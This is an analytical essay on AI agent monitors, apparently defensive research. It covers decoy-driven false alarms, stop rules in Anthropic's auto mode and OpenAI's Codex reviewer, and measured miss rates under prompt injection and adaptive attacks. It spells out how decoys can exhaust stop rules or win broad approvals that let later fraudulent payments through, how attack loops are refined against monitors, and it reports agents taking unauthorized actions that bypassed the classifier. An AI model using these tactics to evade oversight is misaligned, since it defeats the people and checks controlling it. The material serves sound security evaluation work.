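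Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, describe such floods as "alert storms" that exhaust the detector's computer, wear down the security staff and conceal attacks. They tested how well an existing tool, Snot, could cause them in a newer version of Snort than it was designed for. Snot triggered the intended alert for 528 of that version's 1,212 signatures. That version of Snort stopped checking a packet at the first signature it matched, and the researchers found a way to make a serious attack appear in the log as a minor one.

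Patton and colleagues favored using context to fix this. A packet that appears to belong to a connection should count only if the detector has recorded that connection being opened. Kekatos and colleagues later applied the same idea to forged evidence, accepting a known payee only in the answer to a lookup the agent had issued. The idea helps less against decoys in email, because the agent did open the inbox and the decoy is actually in it.

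### Permanent violations and resets

Basic TRAC never revises a "violated" verdict, so a false alarm is permanent and the monitor detects only the first violation of each rule. If the monitor reports violations without blocking anything, a decoy that causes a false "violated" verdict hides any later real violation of the same rule.

Alamdari and colleagues designed TRAC's resetting variant with labeling mistakes in mind. Each reset restores the original formula and discards the stored evidence. Resetting suits an auditor who wants to know how often an agent breaks a rule.

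It is less suited to a monitor that blocks calls, as the office rules show. After the decoy at step 2, the agent tries to send the quotation at step 3, the verdict is "violated" and the formula resets. The restored formula contains no record of the suspicious email, so the agent can send the quotation at step 4. That helps if the email was a decoy, but if it was a real injection, the hijacked agent's second attempt also succeeds.

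The reset after "satisfied" can also cause a false alarm when every label is correct. When the user approves a payment, the payment rule becomes True and resets at once, so the monitor keeps no record of the approval after that step. The agent can pay in the same step without a violation, but if it first looks up the account number and pays one step later, the monitor reports one.

A monitor that blocks calls can avoid both problems by leaving blocked calls out of the trace. Before each call, it works out what the formula would become if the call went ahead. If the result is False, it refuses the call and updates the formula only with the labels for what the agent received. The agent never broke the rule, so the rule never becomes permanently violated. The O `suspicious` latch is still set, and the company has to decide what should release it.

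### Three blocks in a row

In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. After each block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent stops after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the decision passes to a person. In an unattended run, with nobody to ask, the software ends the run. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists unattended runs as starting in manual mode, so they can end this way only if someone has switched auto mode on.

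The stop rule is meant for an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, describes the rule's two counters, one for consecutive blocks and one for total blocks. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count to zero, while the total continues through the session. Users can't change the limit on either count.

After a single false alarm, an agent normally only has to retry. OpenAI reports that its coding agent Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials in internal use.

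False alarms rarely come three in a row if they are independent. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent on its employees' tool calls. In a session of 500 calls, a run of three could begin at any of 498 places, so its probability is at most

498 × 0.004³ ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 31,000

Twenty false blocks in the same session are even less likely, since the expected number is 2. But in a very long session of 5,000 calls, the expected number is 20, so about half of such sessions would reach the limit on total blocks without any attacker.

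Errors may not be independent even in ordinary use, because a retry often resembles the call the classifier just blocked. Suppose, for illustration, that a retry after a false block has a 40 percent chance of being falsely blocked too. Each of the two false blocks expected in 500 calls would then have a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of starting a run of three, and the chance that the session stops would rise to about 27 percent.

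If a decoy gets every related call blocked, three such calls in a row are enough to trigger the stop rule. This is a calculation from the rule, not an observed attack. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool outputs, so text in an email can't affect it directly, but the office agent's labeler does read email. If the company copied the stop rule, the agent might try to email the quotation, then share it as a link, then send it to the customer's second address. The latch would block all three attempts, and an unattended run would end. If the agent did some permitted work between attempts, the consecutive count would restart, and the decoy would need to cause twenty blocks in total.

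The classifier's average false-positive rate is 0.4 percent in the independent case, but a classifier that an attacker can trigger at will with a decoy would have the same rate on a benchmark of ordinary calls. To predict how often a stop rule will halt an agent, the company also needs to know how much one false alarm raises the chance of the next.

OpenAI's Codex has a slightly different rule, which interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Older denials drop out of the count, so false alarms spread over a long turn don't add up and stop it. But a hijacked agent that spaced out its attempts could keep trying for as long as the turn lasts, whereas auto mode would stop it at the twentieth block.

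### Choosing how to respond

The company can respond to an alarm, or to a missing verdict, in several ways. Each leaves something for the sender of a decoy or for a real attacker:

| Response | What a decoy can still cost | What a real attack can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | almost nothing | an unchecked action when the labeler is slow or unsure |
| Fail closed | all the work that depends on the verdict | nothing beyond the delay |
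| Retry another way | a few steps each time | further attempts |
| Latch that expires | work until the expiry | a free hand afterwards |
| Quarantine of the source | everything in the quarantined item | little, unless the agent has already copied the text elsewhere |
| Handing over to a person | time and attention | the person's mistakes |

Whether the monitor fails open or closed should depend on the action. A payment is hard to reverse, so the monitor should hold it until a verdict arrives, but a lookup in the company's own contact list can go ahead. Recording why there was no approval also helps, because an operator who sees only "blocked" can't tell whether the labeler was slow or the payment was dangerous. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

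Retrying a blocked call gives the labeler another chance to label it differently, which can clear a false alarm but can also let an attack through. If a labeler misses a harmful call 5 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a hijacked agent has a 14 percent chance of getting one through in three attempts and a 64 percent chance in twenty. The retry limit therefore has to be low for payments, even though a low limit makes a decoy more disruptive.

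It makes more sense to release the latch when the agent can no longer read the suspicious text than after a fixed time. With O[24h] `suspicious`, a decoy blocks outgoing mail for a day, and its sender can post another one the next day. A real injection may also still be in the agent's history when the latch expires after 24 hours.

To quarantine an email, the software removes it from the agent's history, returns the agent to its state before it read the email, and clears the latch. If the email was a decoy, the agent resumes work. If it was an injection, the email no longer influences the agent. The software also has to undo or check anything the agent wrote after reading the email, such as a new contact or a note to itself. For sessions that keep refusing, Frichette similarly recommends removing the offending content before retrying and isolating the session until someone has cleaned it.

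The company should quarantine the flagged email but be slower to block its sender. Patton and colleagues warned that attackers could forge the source of a false alarm. Someone who can make an email appear to come from the company's main supplier could get that supplier's invoices blocked. Even quarantining one item can delay a genuine order if the decoy is in the same long thread.

### How well people catch what reaches them

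Many of these procedures end with a human decision, and people are not very good at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

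Auto mode correctly blocked 937 commands, 800 of which the testers had approved. If human fallback had given the same people the final decision on each blocked command, and they had decided the same way, they would have reversed 85 percent of the correct blocks. The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person also check everything it allowed would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

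These figures probably make human fallback look worse than it would be. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Nobody told them that a classifier had flagged the command, whereas a person who takes over after a stop knows that something has gone wrong. People also pay more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts.

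Evidence from real use is consistent with the study, however. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the comparison isn't randomized.

The office agent should therefore hand over to a person only rarely, and each handover should show the exact payee, the amount and the reason for the block. Decoys make handovers more frequent, since each one adds a prompt that turns out to be harmless. The tester study suggests that people have little vigilance to begin with and lose most of it by the fiftieth prompt. That study used routine prompts, so nobody has shown that decoys have the same effect, though they probably do.

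### From false alarms to misses

Operators who are tired of alarms may also change the monitor. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many more allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and some of the sessions may have run in them. No attacker caused the prompts, but these figures still show how people react to frequent interruptions about mostly harmless actions.

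An attacker can make it look reasonable to let uncertain payments through. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the company $20,000 and a delayed legitimate one costs $50. Blocking uncertain payments is then worthwhile on average if more than about 1 in 400 of them is fraudulent. If the true share is 1 in 100, the company should block them. Now suppose an attacker sends decoys that make the labeler unsure about many ordinary payments, until there are ten times as many uncertain cases. The fraudulent share falls to 1 in 1,000, and the same calculation favors letting uncertain payments through. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the share is fixed, when the attacker can change it and will change it again once the monitor fails open.

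Under the office rules, a decoy can make a later attack possible even if nobody changes the settings. The decoy gets the quotation blocked, the agent asks for approval, and the user, who can see that the quotation is harmless, approves it. The labeler correctly assigns `approved`. Under the loose payment rule, that approval also covers later payments, so a second email can get the agent to make a transfer that the monitor would have blocked before the approval. The only wrong label in the sequence is the false `suspicious`, which looks like an error on the side of caution.

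An approval that covers only the quotation closes this gap. Similarly, Codex's override lets a user who disagrees with a denial approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewing model still checks.

Broad exceptions need the same care. In auto mode, Anthropic sets aside users' rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, because the commands they cover would never reach the classifier. OpenAI advises users with too many reviews to use narrow rules to adjust what the agent may do without review before they teach the reviewer to accept noisy requests. To counter decoys, the company should also check where the alarms come from. If one sender or web page accounts for most of them, removing that source restores normal work without changing the labeler's threshold.

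## Measuring and reporting error rates under attack

Between March and August 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers published at least six error rates, ranging from zero to 81 percent, for auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. All six can be correct, because each was measured on different inputs and some measure different things. Auto mode's decisions are closer to verdicts on single actions than to labels, but a company testing the office agent's monitor would also find that the error rate depends on the inputs and on what it counts.

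### Six error rates for one monitor

Anthropic itself measured the first three rates in the table and obtained the next two with outside testers. Ji, Li and colleagues independently measured the last one in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026).

| Test | Date and version | Sample | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | March 2026, classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 calls | 0.4% false positives | harmless calls that the classifier blocks |
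| Real actions that overstepped a user's wishes | March 2026, same classifier | 52 actions | 17% misses | dangerous actions that the classifier allows |
| Synthetic data leaks | March 2026, same classifier | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% misses | dangerous actions that the classifier allows |
| Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | mid-2026, before and after hardening | number not given | 12% misses, then 7% | attacks that the classifier misses |
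| Prompt injections | July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each per model | no successes | successful attacks on the whole system |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | April 2026, agent on Sonnet 4.6 | 142 unauthorized actions | 81% misses | unauthorized actions that the whole permission system lets through |

A prompt injection counts as a success only if the agent obeys the planted text and the resulting action gets past auto mode. The 17, 5.7, 12 and 7 percent figures leave out the first condition and cover only dangerous actions that reached the classifier. The 81 percent figure also leaves out the first condition, but it includes actions that the classifier never saw.

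The March figures also show why a false-positive rate means little without a miss rate. Auto mode's quick first stage, used alone, blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls and missed 6.6 percent of the real overeager actions. Adding the slower second stage cut false positives to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. About three in five of the final misses were therefore actions that the first stage caught and the second stage released.

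The 17 percent figure represents only 9 of 52 actions, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample is missing overeager actions that nobody noticed. The 5.7 percent figure has a narrower interval, about 4 to 7 percent. That interval is valid only if the 1,000 generated attempts are independent, and attempts that share a pattern may fail or succeed together.

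### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran the injection test on three Claude models. Each model faced 72 scenarios ten times, which makes 720 attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

For n = 720, the bound is about 0.4 percent. But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent attacks. If a scenario always ends the same way, the test contains only 72 attacks, and the bound is about 4 percent. Between these extremes, statisticians use an effective sample size:

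effective n = 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is 131 attempts and the bound is 2.3 percent. The data can't reveal ρ when every attempt fails, so the fair way to report this result is a bound somewhere between 0.4 and 4 percent.

Even the 4 percent figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The testers had optimized those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among the three. The test therefore measured how well existing attacks transfer to newer models, and an attacker who optimizes against the newer model with auto mode running could do better.

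The zero is also weak evidence about the classifier. Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09 percent with auto mode off. That would be 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The agents almost never obeyed the planted text, so the classifier had very few attacks to block. At that rate, about half of all tests with 720 attempts would show no successes even if the classifier allowed every action.

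The same test was more informative about OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, because the agent it monitors obeyed the attacker more often. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time with the reviewer on, so the reviewer removed about 70 percent of the successes. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published these figures. A company that wants to measure its monitor by counting successful attacks needs an agent that sometimes obeys the attacker, or it has to insert the harmful actions itself.

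### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues tested failures caused by vague user requests rather than by planted content. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when a colleague has a job with a similar name. The researchers wrote 128 requests about deleting code branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many targets it could match and how much damage a mistake would do. For each request, a fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorized.

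The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these had a target outside the authorized set. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0 percent (interval 73.8 to 87.4 percent). A language model judged the individual actions. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6 percent.

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without checking them, since users can review and undo them later. In the test environment, the project folder also held the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, and the agent edited those files directly when it couldn't find the proper command. This gap would probably matter less in a project that keeps no such files.

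The classifier saw the other 91 unauthorized actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3 percent). It blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it saw (31.9 percent), slightly more than the 29.7 percent of unauthorized actions it blocked, which suggests that it could hardly tell the two apart on these requests as a whole. Results differed a good deal by task. When the task was to cancel jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorized actions and only 6 of 57 authorized ones.

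Ji and colleagues link the misses to the classifier's restricted input, because it can't check who owns a job without tool outputs. This restriction protects the classifier from planted text but can raise its error rate on vague requests.

### Why the rates don't conflict

Each miss rate is a conditional probability, P(allowed | dangerous action from D), and D changes from test to test. In Anthropic's sample of real actions, D contains actions that an employee or a later review found objectionable. In the stress test, the researchers deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together. Ji and colleagues so describe their result as showing how much the workload matters, not as refuting the 17 percent. In the tester study, D contains obviously dangerous commands, and auto mode missed 11 percent of them.

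The zero for injections fits with these miss rates because a successful attack takes two steps:

P(success) = P(agent attempts the harm) × P(system allows it | agent attempts it)

If the agent attempts the harm in 0.1 percent of attacks and the permission system allows 81 percent of those attempts, about 0.08 percent of attacks succeed. In 720 attacks, that is an average of about 0.6 successes. The system could therefore allow most ambiguous actions and still show no successful injections in a test of that size.

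In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a crafted attack that got past Claude Code's auto mode. It succeeded in 10 of 15 runs across three variants, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Those runs measure how reliably an attack works once someone has found it, whereas the 720 attempts measure how often 72 older attacks work on new models. The kind of attack also differs, since Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger's isn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never follows instructions from the attacker's website.

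Some harm isn't visible in the action itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but the program behind the command also overwrote source code in one case and deleted three database tables in the other. A benchmark would not include such cases if all of its dangerous actions looked dangerous.

The way a tester gets the agent to propose an action can change the result too. Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode as a separate system, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much agents' defenses leave unprotected, tested it inside Claude Code and had to make the agent issue each test call. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction to issue them was in the agent's system prompt, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message, presumably because the classifier treated the message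 as authorization. Someone testing the office agent's `approved` labeler could make a similar mistake by entering the attacker's request as a user message.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The test that takes the fewest resources replays a fixed set of attacks against every version of a monitor, so a developer can see whether a change made something worse. It can't show what an attacker would do next, and it can miss differences that matter, as with the two known-payee labelers that had identical results on recorded runs.

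Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks. Most of their injections come from real websites. Their adaptive method, BrowseSafe-Adapt, works as follows:

1. It resets the test environment, inserts the original injection into a page and runs the agent.
2. A verifier checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment against a goal that the researchers fixed in advance.
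3. If the attack failed, one language model reviews the run to work out why, and another revises the injection. The user's task and the rest of the page stay the same.
4. The cycle repeats until the attack succeeds or has used 64 attempts. The method keeps an archive of different strategies and sometimes returns to earlier ones, so that it doesn't get stuck on one idea.

The test covered seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. Within 64 attempts, the success rate ranged from 30.66 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.41 percent for Kimi K2.

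Some of that increase comes from extra attempts rather than adaptation, because the first figure allows one attempt and the second allows 64. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.49 to 65.23 percent. If each of 64 independent attempts had a 0.49 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be only 27 percent, so revising the attacks probably made a real difference. For Sonnet 5, which started at 2.05 percent, the same calculation gives 73 percent, far more than the attacks achieved. Its tasks must have differed widely in difficulty, and the totals alone don't show how much the revisions helped. A tester can separate the two effects by also running 64 varied attempts that get no feedback.

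The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. When an attack had to change something in the environment and not just the agent's answer, the success rate was 7.90 percent for Sonnet 5 and 28.52 percent for GPT-5.5. These figures are more relevant to the office agent than the overall rates because it makes payments.

All these figures measure agents, and an injection that fools an agent may not fool a labeler. Chen and colleagues also asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. An adaptive test of a monitor therefore has to revise the attack against the agent and the labeler together.

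Detectors also do badly when an attacker optimizes against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked four detectors with an automated search that had access to each detector's score. The search succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent of the time against the fourth.

The same loop can measure false alarms if the verifier counts a decoy as successful when the monitor blocks a harmless action. The attacking model revises the decoy until that happens.

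### Held-out attacks and human attackers

Once a developer has fixed the weaknesses that a test found, repeating the test mostly checks the fixes. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes how a pilot with Anthropic dealt with this. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The pilot inserted failures of differing severity into records of real coding work and also used fixed monitoring benchmarks.

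On the held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12 percent, the new rate would be about 8 percent (half of 12, plus 2 percent of 88). That is close to the 7 percent Anthropic reports for both sets together, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from the attacks it had studied.

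A held-out set protects against tuning to the test, but it doesn't include attacks designed to beat the hardened classifier. The 7 percent is the miss rate for attacks that existed before the hardening or resemble those that did. To measure the hardened version's error rate under attack, the testers would have to develop new attacks against it.

People can also find attacks that an automated search doesn't try. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defenses, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people together made far more varied attempts than one program. The search also dates from 2025, and the coordinated AI attackers that Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2026 are probably much stronger. A company with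 a small budget could start with an AI attacker, then pay a few experts to look for kinds of attack the AI hasn't tried.

### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret an error rate under attack without knowing how the tester produced it. A useful report would state:

- what the attacker knows and can write, and what feedback each attempt gives
- how many attempts the attacker gets, what counts as one, and the results at several budgets
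- which version of the agent and monitor the testers attacked, and which version they developed the attacks on
- how often the labeler omits each label wrongly and how often it assigns it wrongly, with and without an attacker
- how often the verdict is wrong in each direction, and whether harm followed
- what the monitor costs in harmless runs
- how many separate scenarios lie behind each number, with intervals based on them

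A report should take particular care to describe the feedback available to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's parameters, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. Someone who emails the office agent may see even less, perhaps only whether a payment arrives. Testing with a better-informed attacker is still worthwhile, because details of a system can leak and attacks developed on one model can work on another, but the report shouldn't present the result as the success rate of an ordinary stranger.

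A confidence interval has to be calculated from the right unit, such as requests rather than individual actions. Ji and colleagues drew 128 requests at random from their set of 128, allowing repeats, and recalculated the miss rate from all the actions in the drawn requests. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results. The choice of unit hardly mattered in this case, since treating all 142 unauthorized actions as independent gives almost the same interval. In the injection test, however, it changes the bound tenfold. Resampling doesn't help there, because every resample of 720 failures also contains only failures, so a tester has to calculate the bound from the number of scenarios. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of how to verify which model a coding service runs, reports such bounds alongside error rates of zero. It gives "0 to 4.3 percent" for no false positives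 in 84 cases and "0 to 8.4 percent" for none in 42.

Error rates should also cover inputs that get no valid answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on 160 inputs built from 40 scenarios, and keeps failed and unavailable outputs in the denominator. One guardrail gave an invalid answer to 67 of the 160 inputs. Without those, its score would have covered only the 93 inputs it could handle. For a monitor that blocks calls, it would be better still to count a missing label as an allowed call if the monitor fails open and as a blocked call if it fails closed.

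Besides raising false alarms, a monitor can delay benign work and add expense. *Shall We Approve?* presents a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and examines the effects before deciding whether to approve it. The paper reports a median wait of 3.2 seconds per approval, a 95th-percentile wait of 6.4 seconds, and a cost of 1.9 cents per task. Without this evidence, the same reviewer cost 1.7 cents per task and had a similar median wait, but its 95th-percentile wait was 11.4 seconds. A company could weigh these figures against the harm that the extra evidence prevents.

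### An invented report for the office agent

All the numbers in this example are invented. The monitor enforces the two original office rules, and its labeler reads the whole trace. The attacker can send email, knows the rules and which model the labeler uses, and sees only replies and incoming payments. An attempt is one email. The testers used 60 separate tasks for each row and developed every attack against the current version. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent intervals.

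| Error | Ordinary tests | Attacker with 1 email | Attacker with up to 50 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: missed `suspicious` | 4 of 200 (0.5–5%) | 6 of 60 (4–21%) | 27 of 60 (32–58%) |
| Label: false `suspicious` | 10 of 1,000 (0.5–1.8%) | 18 of 60 (19–43%) | 54 of 60 (79–96%) |
| Label: missed `approved` | 6 of 150 (1.5–8.5%) | 1 of 60 (0–9%) | 3 of 60 (1–14%) |
| Label: false `approved` | 2 of 1,000 (0–0.7%) | 2 of 60 (0–12%) | 15 of 60 (15–38%) |
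| Label: missed or false `pay` or `external` | 0 of 500 (0–0.7%) | 0 of 60 (0–6%) | 0 of 60 (0–6%) |
| Verdict: unapproved payment, no violation reported | 2 of 100 (0.2–7%) | 1 of 60 (0–9%) | 9 of 60 (7–27%) |
| Verdict: forbidden message sent, no violation reported | 3 of 100 (0.6–8.5%) | 3 of 60 (1–14%) | 12 of 60 (11–32%) |
| Verdict: harmless work blocked | 12 of 600 (1–3.5%) | 15 of 60 (15–38%) | 51 of 60 (73–93%) |

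In the invented report's 600 harmless runs, the monitor delayed checked calls by a median of 2 seconds and by 7 seconds at the 95th percentile, cost 2 cents per run, and handed 9 runs to a person.

On the ordinary tests, false `approved` has the lowest rate of the four errors that depend on free text, at 0.2 percent, and missed `approved` has the highest, at 4 percent. A developer who saw only these rates would work on the missed approvals. But with 50 emails, an attacker causes a false `approved` on 15 of the 60 tasks. On 9 of those, an unapproved payment goes out unnoticed. On the other 6, the agent didn't make the payment, so the report needs separate rows for labels and verdicts.

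The zeros for `pay` and `external` are weak evidence on their own, because a test of 60 tasks can't rule out an error rate of 6 percent. The zero for `pay` is easier to trust because the labeler reads only the recorded tool name for that label.

The problem in the last row may be the most urgent, because a single email blocks harmless work on a quarter of the tasks. Quarantining flagged emails would address it, and accepting approvals only from the user's own messages would address the hidden payments. After either change, the testers should develop new attacks before they fill in the table again, because the old ones targeted the previous labeler.
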